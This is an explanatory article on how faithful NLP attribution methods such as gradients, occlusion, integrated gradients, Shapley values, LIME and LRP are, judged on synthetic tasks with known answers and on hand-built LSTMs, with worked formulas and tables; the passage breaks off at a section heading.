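# How the faithfulness of attribution methods in NLP depends on the task: evidence from synthetic language tasks

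## Token attribution, faithfulness and known answers

In natural language processing (NLP), an attribution method scores each word or word-piece of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. Developers use the scores to debug classifiers and to check whether a prediction rests on sensible evidence. The scores only help if they reflect what the network actually used, a property called faithfulness. Faithfulness is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody knows beforehand which words a trained network will use. Researchers therefore build synthetic language tasks in which they decide which words determine the answer, then check whether the method gives those words high scores. A given method finds them almost every time on some tasks but does no better than chance on others.

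### One sentence, one decision

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 methods, gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels the text "This movie is great. I love it." as "positive".

A classifier like this works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The network transforms these lists layer by layer and produces one final number, called a logit, for each possible answer. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. A higher logit for "positive" makes that answer more probable if the other logits stay the same.

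Suppose a method gives "great" a score of 2.0 and "movie" a score of 0.1. These scores are easiest to interpret under occlusion, where they mean that blanking out "great" lowers the "positive" logit by 2.0 and blanking out "movie" lowers it by 0.1. Occlusion is a perturbation method, which means it changes the input, runs the network again and compares the outputs. A perturbation can also replace "great" with "OK" instead of blanking it out. LIME and Shapley-value methods, which are also perturbation methods, remove many different subsets of tokens and estimate each token's effect from all the runs.

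Gradient methods score tokens without changing the sentence. A gradient measures how fast the logit would change if the numbers in a token's embedding changed slightly. A large gradient at "great" means that even a slight shift in that embedding, say towards "good", would change the output. Gradient methods also need less computation than occlusion. As Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, one forward and one backward pass through the network yield a score for every token, while occlusion needs a separate run for each. Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't fit neatly into either family. It starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the tokens.

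Attribution methods can disagree about the same token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a film review, a sentence classified by the language model BERT. The token "eastwood" gets the highest score in the sentence from the gradient norm (the size of the slope, ignoring direction), but the lowest from LIME and from gradient × input, which multiplies the slope by the embedding. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one, places it somewhere in between. A developer who suspects that the classifier has linked certain names with a label could find evidence for or against this, depending on which method they used.

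Such disagreement is not unusual. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They consider the question of which explanation is correct usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance through its own choices, such as what replaces an absent token. That is fair mathematically, but the developer's question about "eastwood" still has an answer, because the classifier either relies on the name to some degree or doesn't.

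### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Earlier work often conflated the two. They give the example of a hypothetical judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

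Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If readers were asked which words they would rely on and then shown their own answers as the explanation, they would find it perfectly plausible, though it would have nothing to do with the model. Cases between these extremes are harder to judge. If a method highlights "the" and "a" in a film review, the method may be wrong, or the classifier may really rely on articles because of some quirk in its training data, and we can't tell which from the highlights alone.

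Human approval therefore cannot be used to test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out testing it by how well people perform when they use the explanations. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that look better and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is random.

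Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Researchers had mostly done so, and had disproved the faithfulness of one method after another by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. A test that every method will fail doesn't help anyone choose a method. They asked instead for a graded notion that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for practical use, and they suggested that the grade might belong to particular models and tasks, or to particular regions of the input. For instance, a method might be unfaithful for some question-answering task but faithful for the sentiment of film reviews. They offered this as a possibility and had no measurements to support it.

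A more exact definition arrived in August 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only with respect to a given model, a family of interventions (such as replacing a token with a mask) and a tolerance. They set two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict what the interventions do to the output, to within the tolerance. If the scores imply that masking "great" will lower the logit by 2.0, and it actually falls by 1.9, the attribution passes at a tolerance of 0.2 and fails at 0.05.
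- Validity: the model's training covered the altered inputs. A model that never met a masked token in training has to extrapolate when it gets one, and the fall in the logit may owe more to the strange input than to the loss of "great".

Both gradient and perturbation methods have problems with ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues fault gradients on agreement, since the slope for a tiny change need not predict the effect of removing a whole word, and they fault perturbation methods on validity. (Occlusion automatically satisfies agreement when the intervention is blanking out a single token, because its score is the observed change.) Their remedy is to train the model on masked text from the start, as they did with Steerling-8B, so the definition suits the model they built. It is still useful, because anyone who adopts it has to name the model and the intervention before calling a method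 faithful. The definition does not include the task, but the task still affects faithfulness through the model, which learns something different on each task.

A highlighted word can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose that "great" and "I love it" would each be enough for a model to predict "positive". Keeping only "great" preserves the prediction, so highlighting it does well if the highlight is taken to mean that the word is sufficient. Deleting "great" changes little because "I love it" remains, so the same highlight does badly if it is taken to mean that the prediction depends on the word. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that each of three existing criteria, including these two, can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from another. They interpret the criteria as versions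 of one shared requirement that leaves some choices open, which have to be made according to the purpose of the explanation.

### Four ways to fix the answer in advance

Checking whether a method picks out the sentiment words in real reviews would again measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Bastings and colleagues recount the case of BERT classifiers that were trained on film reviews and learned to largely ignore the rest of the text whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A faithful method would highlight the rating, but it would be marked wrong against an answer key made of sentiment words. As Hao (2020) describes in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, the general difficulty is that a word may get a high score either because the network relies on it or because the method has misjudged it, and nobody can tell which without already understanding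 the network.

Researchers often don't know which tokens a network uses, so they test attribution methods on tasks designed to make it rely on particular tokens. These tests are only as reliable as the evidence that the network really uses those tokens, and the strength of that evidence varies a good deal.

Hao sets the weights of small LSTMs by hand. LSTMs are networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. One of Hao's networks holds a single counter that goes up at every "a" and down at every "b", and it answers "True" if the string contains more a's than b's. Each symbol moves the counter by the same amount, so the attribution scores for the two letters should be about equal in size and opposite in sign. Because Hao chose every weight, we know how the network works without having to infer it from behaviour. Bastings and colleagues object that findings from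 such networks may not hold for real datasets.

Another approach is to train a network on an artificial task, so that it learns its own weights and the researcher controls only the data. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add two numbers hidden at random positions in a sequence of irrelevant numbers. The networks were trained on sequences of 4 to 10 steps but still gave almost exactly the right sum on sequences of 13 and 14, which would be hard to do without using the two numbers. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained networks to tell well-formed strings of an artificial grammar from minimally corrupted copies, until accuracy reached 100% on both training and test strings. They argue that only the rules of the grammar solve the task completely, so a perfect network must have learned them. They call this a grey box,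 in contrast to the glass box of hand-set weights. Researchers can be confident about which information the network uses without knowing how it computes with it.

Bastings and colleagues plant a rule in natural text by adding new tokens to the vocabulary and inserting them into copies of real reviews, where they determine the label. In the simplest version, one token always means "negative" and another always means "positive". The altered copies make the training set 20% larger, but most of the data is still natural, so the network also has to learn ordinary sentiment. Two checks use a test set in which every example contains the planted rule. Networks trained on the mixed data should score close to 100%, and those in the study all scored at least 99.7%. Networks trained only on the original data should score at chance, and they scored 50%. Together, the checks show that the network applies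 the rule and that nothing else in those examples reveals the label, though most of the network remains a black box.

**Prompts with one decisive example.** Large language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) write prompts in which nearly all the examples fit two rules. Turning "aa" into "aaaa", for instance, could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. One other example, "vvv" into "vvvvv", fits only the first rule. Natural prompts are unsuitable, they explain, because several examples might be equally informative, or the model might answer from prior knowledge and use none of them. To make sure that the models could use the decisive example, they fine-tuned them on each task (gave them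 extra training on it) and discarded every prompt that a model answered wrongly. This is good evidence that the models used the decisive example across many prompts, but weaker evidence for any one prompt, since a guess between two rules is right half the time.

The correct answer is generally less certain when the network and text more closely resemble those used in practice. Jumelet and Zuidema found that results on small formal languages may not predict results on a large natural-language task, which they call the Attribution Generalisation problem. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat passing tests with a constructed answer as a necessary condition. Failing such a test reveals a real fault in the method, but a method that passes may still fail on ordinary text.

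### Scoring a method against a known answer

Most of these studies rank the tokens by score and measure how near the top the correct ones are. For example, if an input has ten tokens and two of them are planted, method A might rank the planted tokens first and sixth, and method B might rank them second and third.

Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* tokens that were planted, where *k* is the number of planted tokens. Here *k* is 2, and both methods have one planted token in their top two, so both score 0.5. The rank is how far down the list one must go to find all the planted tokens, which is six places for A and three for B. The mean rank is the average of this over all test inputs, and lower is better. Bastings and colleagues report both measures because precision alone would hide the difference between A and B. A developer who uses A finds half of the rule immediately but may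 not look far enough down the list to find the rest.

For prompts, Ye and colleagues add up the token scores within each worked example and rank the examples by total. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts in which the decisive example ranks first, and top-2 accuracy is the share in which it ranks first or second. If it ranks first, second, second and fifth in four prompts, top-1 accuracy is 25% and top-2 accuracy is 75%. The reason for the looser measure is that the decisive example settles the rule only when compared with another, so a model has to use at least two examples.

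The random baseline is the score a shuffled ranking would get. For the ten-token input, it is a precision of 0.2 and a mean rank of about 7.3. For a prompt with ten examples, it is 10% for top-1 and 20% for top-2. The baseline depends on input length, which matters when comparing tasks. Bastings and colleagues use two film-review datasets, one averaging 20 tokens per input and the other about 200. A shuffled ranking would put a single planted token on top about once in 20 tries with the shorter inputs and once in 200 with the longer ones.

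## What the methods compute, and which tasks defeat them in theory

Some failures on these tests follow from a method's formula alone. When a task has two tokens and a simple rule, calculating the scores by hand shows which methods miss a token that matters. In the formulas below, f is the output to be explained, usually a logit, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the token embeddings.

### The formulas

Gradient methods start from the partial derivatives of f with respect to each number in the embedding of token i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ. The gradient norm reduces these derivatives to one score. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. Some studies keep the signs instead. Bastings and colleagues include the mean of the derivatives among their variants, and Hao sums them. Derivatives of opposite sign then cancel, so a token with derivatives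 0.3 and −0.3 has an L2 norm of 0.42 but a signed sum of 0.

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how this differs from the gradient alone with an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so any extra dollar should go into B. But if the investor has put $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B, gradient × input gives 105,000 and 10,000, the amounts that A and B contribute to the final capital.

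Occlusion scores token i by the difference f(x) − f(x with token i at its baseline). The baseline, such as a vector of zeros or a mask token, stands in for an absent token.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also needs a baseline, x′. The score is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′).

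As α goes from 0 to 1, all the token embeddings move together from the baseline to their actual values, and the integral averages the gradient along this path. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by summing gradients at 20 to 300 points. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. No real token has an all-zero embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

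Shapley values come from game theory. They also start from the baseline, but they bring in whole tokens one at a time. The change in f when a token arrives may depend on which tokens are already there, so the Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders of arrival. According to *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), no other method satisfies these four requirements together:

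- the scores sum to the total change in output;
- interchangeable tokens get equal scores;
- a token that never changes anything gets 0;
- the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

Ten tokens already have 3,628,800 orders, so software usually works from a sample.

LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the steps. The software makes 5,000 copies of the text by default, deletes a random selection of words from each and runs the network on every copy. It then finds the coefficients β that minimise Σ π(y − β·z)², where y is the network's output for a copy, z is a list of 1s and 0s for the words present and absent, and π is a weight that is larger for copies with fewer deletions. Each word's coefficient is its score. A setting called the bandwidth controls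 how quickly the weights fall as more words are deleted, and nobody has a principled way to choose it. In one of the paper's examples, the score of the word "came" changes from negative to positive as the bandwidth grows.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance backwards from each unit j to the units i that feed it:

rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ × (wⱼᵢ aᵢ / zⱼ)

In this rule, aᵢ is the output of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight on its connection to j, and zⱼ is the total input to j. If j has a relevance of 6 and receives 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get relevances of 4 and 2. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that the result equals gradient × input with the slope of each non-linear unit replaced by the ratio of its output to its input.

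### Four rules for two tokens

Let each embedding be a single number, 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent. Both tokens are present in the input, (1,1), and absent from the baseline, (0,0). The table shows the calculation for token 1. Token 2 gets the same scores because every rule treats the two tokens alike.

| Rule | f(1,1) | Gradient × input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
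|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | ∫ 1 dα = 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| AND: x₁x₂ | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | ∫ α dα = 1/2 | (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 |
| OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 − x₂ = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | ∫ (1 − α) dα = 1/2 | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 |
| Exclusive-or: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 − 2x₂ = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | ∫ (1 − 2α) dα = 0 | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 |

In the AND row, the derivative of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1 at the real input. Removing token 1 takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion also gives 1. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the path from (0,0) to (1,1), where x₂ equals α, and the average of α between 0 and 1 is 1/2. For the Shapley value, adding token 1 first changes nothing and adding it second raises the output by 1, so the average is again 1/2.

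The plain gradient equals gradient × input here because each token has the value 1. The gradient norm drops the sign, so it gives 1 rather than −1 for exclusive-or. A token scored −1 would rank last in a test that uses signed scores but first in one that uses absolute values.

LIME agrees with integrated gradients and Shapley values on all four rules, at least for long texts with nearly equal weights. Under those conditions, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply that if a rule requires p words to be present together, LIME gives each word a score of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)). This is 1 for a single word and 1/2 for each of two. Mardaoui and Garreau also prove that LIME's scores for a sum of models are the sums of the separate scores. Each word therefore scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 under OR and 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 under exclusive-or.

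For LRP we need an actual network, because the method divides relevance among units. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. AND can be written as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and LRP then gives each token 1 and the constant −1. OR can be written as x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and each token then gets 1 − 1 = 0. These scores match gradient × input because a ReLU that is switched on has an output-to-input ratio of 1 and a slope of 1. Exclusive-or is an exception because its output is 0, so LRP has no relevance to distribute and every score is 0.

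LRP can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues' example is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). Both output 1 at the input (3,1). If the constants get no share of the relevance, x₁ scores 1.5 in the first network and 2 in the second.

AND is defined only at the four combinations of 0 and 1, so its gradients depend on the formula chosen to extend it to values in between, which the table does not show. The formula x₁²x₂ is also a correct AND, but its gradients at (1,1) are 2 and 1, and integrated gradients gives the tokens 2/3 and 1/3. Occlusion and Shapley values stay the same because they use only the four combinations. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which integrated gradients divides a joint term according to the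 power of each variable in it, while Shapley values divide it according to the number of variables in it.

### Redundant cues and cancelling effects

Every method gives the same answer for the sum. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion always agree on linear models. They also found that the methods gave almost the same scores on a very shallow network trained on film reviews, and concluded that each word contributed to the output more or less independently of its context.

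When tokens interact, no pair of scores can predict the effect of every removal. Under AND, removing either token lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. To predict all three removals, the two scores would each have to be 1 and also sum to 1, which is impossible. Occlusion scores correctly predict the single removals, while integrated gradients and Shapley values correctly predict the joint removal. All three methods pass a test that only checks whether the two tokens rank above irrelevant ones.

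Occlusion and gradients do worse on OR. If "great" and "I love it" are each enough to make a review positive, both score 0, the same as a word that the classifier ignores. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network in which occlusion and the gradient both give 0 in this way. Hao found the same problem in a hand-built network that detects an "a" followed later by a "b". In the string "aacb", occlusion and gradient × input gave both a's a score of 0, because either one is enough.

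Methods that average do give redundant cues nonzero scores, but the scores shrink as the number of cues grows. With ten interchangeable cues, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each one a score of 1/10, and a single cue with a modest independent effect could outrank them all. Also, if two cues always occur together in the training data, one trained network may rely on the first and another equally accurate network on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such conditions no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

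Exclusive-or reverses the result. Suppose a classifier for negative opinions reads "interesting", "not interesting", "uninteresting" and "not uninteresting". The opinion is negative if exactly one of "not" and "un" is present. When both are present, deleting either one changes the answer, and occlusion and gradients detect this. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give both tokens 0, because the scores must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is 0 here, and the two tokens are interchangeable, so their scores must be equal. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows that integrated gradients on a trained network gives identical scores to an input with both features on and an input with both off. The paper's proposed scores for pairs of features do distinguish the two inputs.

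Cancellation can also hide a token that determines which other tokens the network uses. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs rules in which a switch determines which part of the input counts. A small version is (1 − s)x₁ + s·x₂, where s is the switch. When all three tokens are present (equal to 1), the output is x₂, and x₁ has no effect. With a baseline of zeros, however, Shapley values and integrated gradients give 1/2 to each of x₁ and x₂ and 0 to the switch. Occlusion describes this input better, giving 1 to x₂ and 0 to x₁, but it also gives the switch 0, because flipping the switch only changes the output from x₂ to x₁, which has the same value.

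Methods that change one token and leave the rest of the text in place fail when cues are redundant, and methods that average over partly empty inputs fail when effects cancel. Each group includes methods from different families. Occlusion, a perturbation method, and gradient × input, a gradient method, both fail on OR. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, which also come from different families, both fail on exclusive-or.

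### Saturation

A unit is saturated when its output has levelled off and barely responds to its input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the whole output is due to x. Occlusion credits x with the full output, because setting x back to 0 lowers the output by 1.

With two tokens, saturation can make either one redundant. The function tanh, common in LSTMs, is steep near 0 and flattens as its output approaches 1. The next table gives each token's score for f = tanh(k(x₁ + x₂)) at (1,1). A larger k pushes the unit further into its flat region.

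| k | f(1,1) | Gradient × input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients, Shapley value and LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.210 | 0.299 | 0.381 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.202 | 0.482 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.035 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.000002 | 0.0007 | 0.500 |

The gradient is k(1 − tanh²(2k)), and occlusion is tanh(2k) − tanh(k). For large k these are roughly 4k·e^(−4k) and 2e^(−2k). Both approach 0, but the gradient does so much faster because it measures the slope only at the input, where the function is flat, while occlusion moves halfway back to the baseline. As k grows, the rule changes from nearly a sum to an OR, and the scores approach those in the OR row. LRP matches integrated gradients here, whereas it matched gradient × input in the ReLU networks, even though the task is the same and only the type of unit differs.

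Gradients can still rank tokens correctly when saturation makes them small. For example, if a network computes tanh(k(2x₁ + x₂)), saturation multiplies both gradients by the same tiny factor, so token 1 still scores twice as high as token 2 until the computer rounds both to 0. Saturation distorts the ranking more when it affects an inner unit that reads only some of the tokens, because it shrinks those tokens' scores toward 0 but not the others'. Researchers can measure these effects directly in Hao's networks, where they can set the saturation by hand.

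Saturation also occurs in large trained networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) examined Inception, an image classifier, by scaling pictures up from black. For most pictures, the output had levelled off by a fifth of full intensity, and the scores before the final conversion to probabilities levelled off too. The paper hypothesizes that gradients saturate only after the network has learned a feature well. If so, gradients would be least informative about the cues a network has learned best. This would be a problem for synthetic tasks, where researchers usually train until accuracy is close to 100%.

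### The impossibility theorems

The OR and saturation cases suggest that completeness is desirable. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also treats it as desirable. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy that paper's three principles, while gradient × input and occlusion do not. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), however, calls completeness overly restrictive.

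*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing when a user wants to know how the model behaves near the real input, for instance whether a slightly larger value of one feature would raise the output. A method is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, meet both conditions.

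An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A computes f = x. Model B computes 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that, so its output rises to 1.2 and then falls. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. The score therefore cannot distinguish the two models, even though a slight increase in x from the input raises A's output and lowers B's.

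The general proof does the same for any behaviour and any score. Bilodeau and colleagues fix how the model behaves in a small neighbourhood of the input, then change the function outside it to give the score any value they choose. They assume that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the changed functions. The changes need only two linear pieces, so ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

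They state the result in the language of hypothesis tests. Suppose the user has to decide whether the output rises or falls. Sensitivity is the rate at which the user says "falls" when it does fall, and specificity is the rate at which the user says "rises" when it does rise. Someone who ignores the model and says "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem says that for any procedure based only on the scores,

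specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is exactly what such guessing achieves.

Both rates are for the worst model in the class, so the theorem doesn't rule out good results on trained networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text, and tested whether attribution methods could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

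The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because it isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer the sensitivity question perfectly if the neighbourhood is small enough, while complete and linear methods do no better than guessing even there. This advantage is limited to questions about tiny changes, so it doesn't make the gradient a better method in general.

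The theorem may not apply when each token is treated as either present or absent. Its proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, as the numbers in an embedding do, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend only to discrete inputs with more than a few values. But exclusive-or shows a similar problem without the theorem. At the input (1,1), integrated gradients and Shapley values give both tokens a score of 0, whether the network computes exclusive-or or ignores the tokens and always outputs 0. Yet deleting one token changes the output of the exclusive-or network from 0 to 1 and has no effect on the other network.

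One can still choose a specific question and test it by running the model. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues' procedure tries n random values of that feature and reports an effect if the output ever changes by more than a threshold ε. It never reports an effect that isn't there. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, the procedure misses a real effect with probability (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, where δ is the width of the range it searches. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to find more than 90% of the real effects, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

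For text, occlusion measures how the classifier's output changes when one word is deleted. Doing the same for every pair of words in a 20-word sentence takes 190 runs, and doing it for every subset takes about a million. A developer who wants to know which words the classifier relies on has to decide whether that means the effect of deleting single words, pairs or larger subsets, and the choice matters most when cues are redundant.

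A method outside the theorem's conditions is not necessarily accurate. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, is one such method. It is neither complete nor linear because only the differences between its scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions that the model might be computing. Gradients fail this test too if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP fails it if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative when the possibilities are limited, for example to functions with small slopes and little curvature or to trees of limited depth.

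A synthetic task constrains what a network computes only at the inputs that the task contains. For example, networks that compute x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ both solve AND perfectly, but their gradients differ.

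## Hand-built networks that recognise formal languages

A network that reads text has to carry information from early words to later ones, which the two-token rules don't involve. Hao built small LSTMs that do this, setting every weight by hand, and ran five attribution methods on them: occlusion, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and saliency. Hao defines saliency as the signed sum of a token's derivatives, not the gradient norm.

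An LSTM's memory is a list of numbers, the cell state c, which it updates at every symbol:

c = f × (previous c) + i × g

h = o × tanh(c)

Here g is the new content, which depends on the current symbol and the previous h. The output layer and the next step use h, a version of the memory. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f controls how much old memory stays, the input gate i controls how much new content goes in, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory appears in h. Hao pushes the gates close to 0 or 1, so they work like switches. The network receives each letter as a list with a 1 in that letter's position and zeros elsewhere, and a blank as a list of zeros.

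### Three tasks and four networks

Hao took the tasks from earlier research on whether LSTMs can count, connect symbols that are far apart and keep track of nesting.

- Counting: this is the task described earlier, with "True" for strings such as "aaab" that have more a's than b's, and opposite scores of about equal size expected for the two letters.
- Subsequences: the answer is "True" if the string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with or without other letters in between. "acb" is "True" because a b follows an a, and "aaa" is "False". Letters that belong to such a pair should get nonzero scores and the rest should get 0.
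- Brackets: the network reads an unfinished string of brackets and names the next closing bracket. "[([]" needs ")", while "[()]" needs "None" because nothing is open. The last unclosed bracket should get the largest score.

The counting network adds about 0.46 to its single counter for each *a* and subtracts the same amount for each *b*. The "True" logit is the tanh of the final count. The "False" logit is a constant, equal to half the "True" logit that a single *a* would produce.

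Hao built two networks for the subsequence task. One has seven counters. Four count the a's, b's, c's and d's, and the other three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a listed pair with an earlier letter. After "aaabbc", the letter counters are at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the pair counters are at 2, 1 and 0. An a opens the input gate that lets a later b add to a pair counter, but never adds to one itself.

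The other subsequence network simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads letters. The LSTM has one unit for each combination of state and most recent letter. At every step, the forget gate erases the memory and the network stores the new combination.

The bracket network keeps a stack, a list from which only the top item can be removed. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes one when a closing bracket arrives. To find the new top item, it multiplies the stored brackets (1 for round, −1 for square) by powers of 2 that increase towards the top, then adds the results, so that the top bracket outweighs everything beneath it. It then multiplies the sum by a large number and applies tanh, which gives almost exactly 1 or −1.

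All four networks solve their tasks perfectly. Hao cites evidence that trained LSTMs learn to use memory units as counters on similar languages, so the counter networks resemble what training can produce.

### Counting

In "aaabb", the count ends at 0.46 and the "True" logit is 0.43. The scores each method should give can be calculated from Hao's weights. Blanking an *a* takes the count to 0, so occlusion scores each *a* at 0.43. Blanking a *b* raises the logit to 0.73, so each *b* gets −0.30. The sizes differ because tanh flattens as the count grows. Consistent with this, Hao found that occlusion gave smaller scores to the rarer letter. Gradient × input gives each *a* 0.32 and each *b* −0.32, while integrated gradients gives them 0.43 and −0.43.

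Hao writes in the conclusion that gradient × input and integrated gradients fully matched expectations on counting, and that nothing else did. The abstract's claim that all five methods fail to produce the expected explanations is right only in the sense that every method fails on at least one network.

Signed saliency gives every letter in every string a score of 0. Each position has a slot for a and a slot for b, and the derivatives in the two slots are equal and opposite whichever letter is present, so they sum to 0. The gradient norm would avoid these zero scores, but it would give all the letters in "aaabb" the same score of 0.45, so it would not show that a's and b's have opposite effects.

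LRP gives a score of 0 to every letter in an opening stretch of the string that has equal numbers of a's and b's. In "aabbb", only the last b gets a nonzero score. LRP divides the relevance of the final count between the last letter and the previous count. The count after "aabb" is 0, so neither it nor the four letters that produced it get any relevance.

Hao tested this explanation by lowering m, the constant that holds the gates open. With a smaller m, the gates leak slightly, so the count no longer returns exactly to 0. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one balanced prefix.

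| m | Average count when it should be 0 | Accuracy (%) | Strings whose balanced stretch scored 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.00874 | 90.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.00348 | 96.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | −0.00132 | 99.8 | 6.5 |
| 7 | −0.000491 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| 8 | −0.000181 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| 9 | −0.0000668 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| 10 | −0.0000246 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| 11 | −0.00000905 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

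From m = 7 upwards, the networks answer every test string correctly, but the share of strings with a blank stretch rises from 22% to nearly 100%. This rise can't be predicted from the networks' answers, and only networks that make mistakes largely avoid blank stretches.

Every method also gives a blank result for the "False" logit, which is correct here because that logit is constant across inputs. The blank would still puzzle a developer who wanted to know why the network answered "False" to "aabbb", which it did because the "True" logit was low.

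### Subsequences

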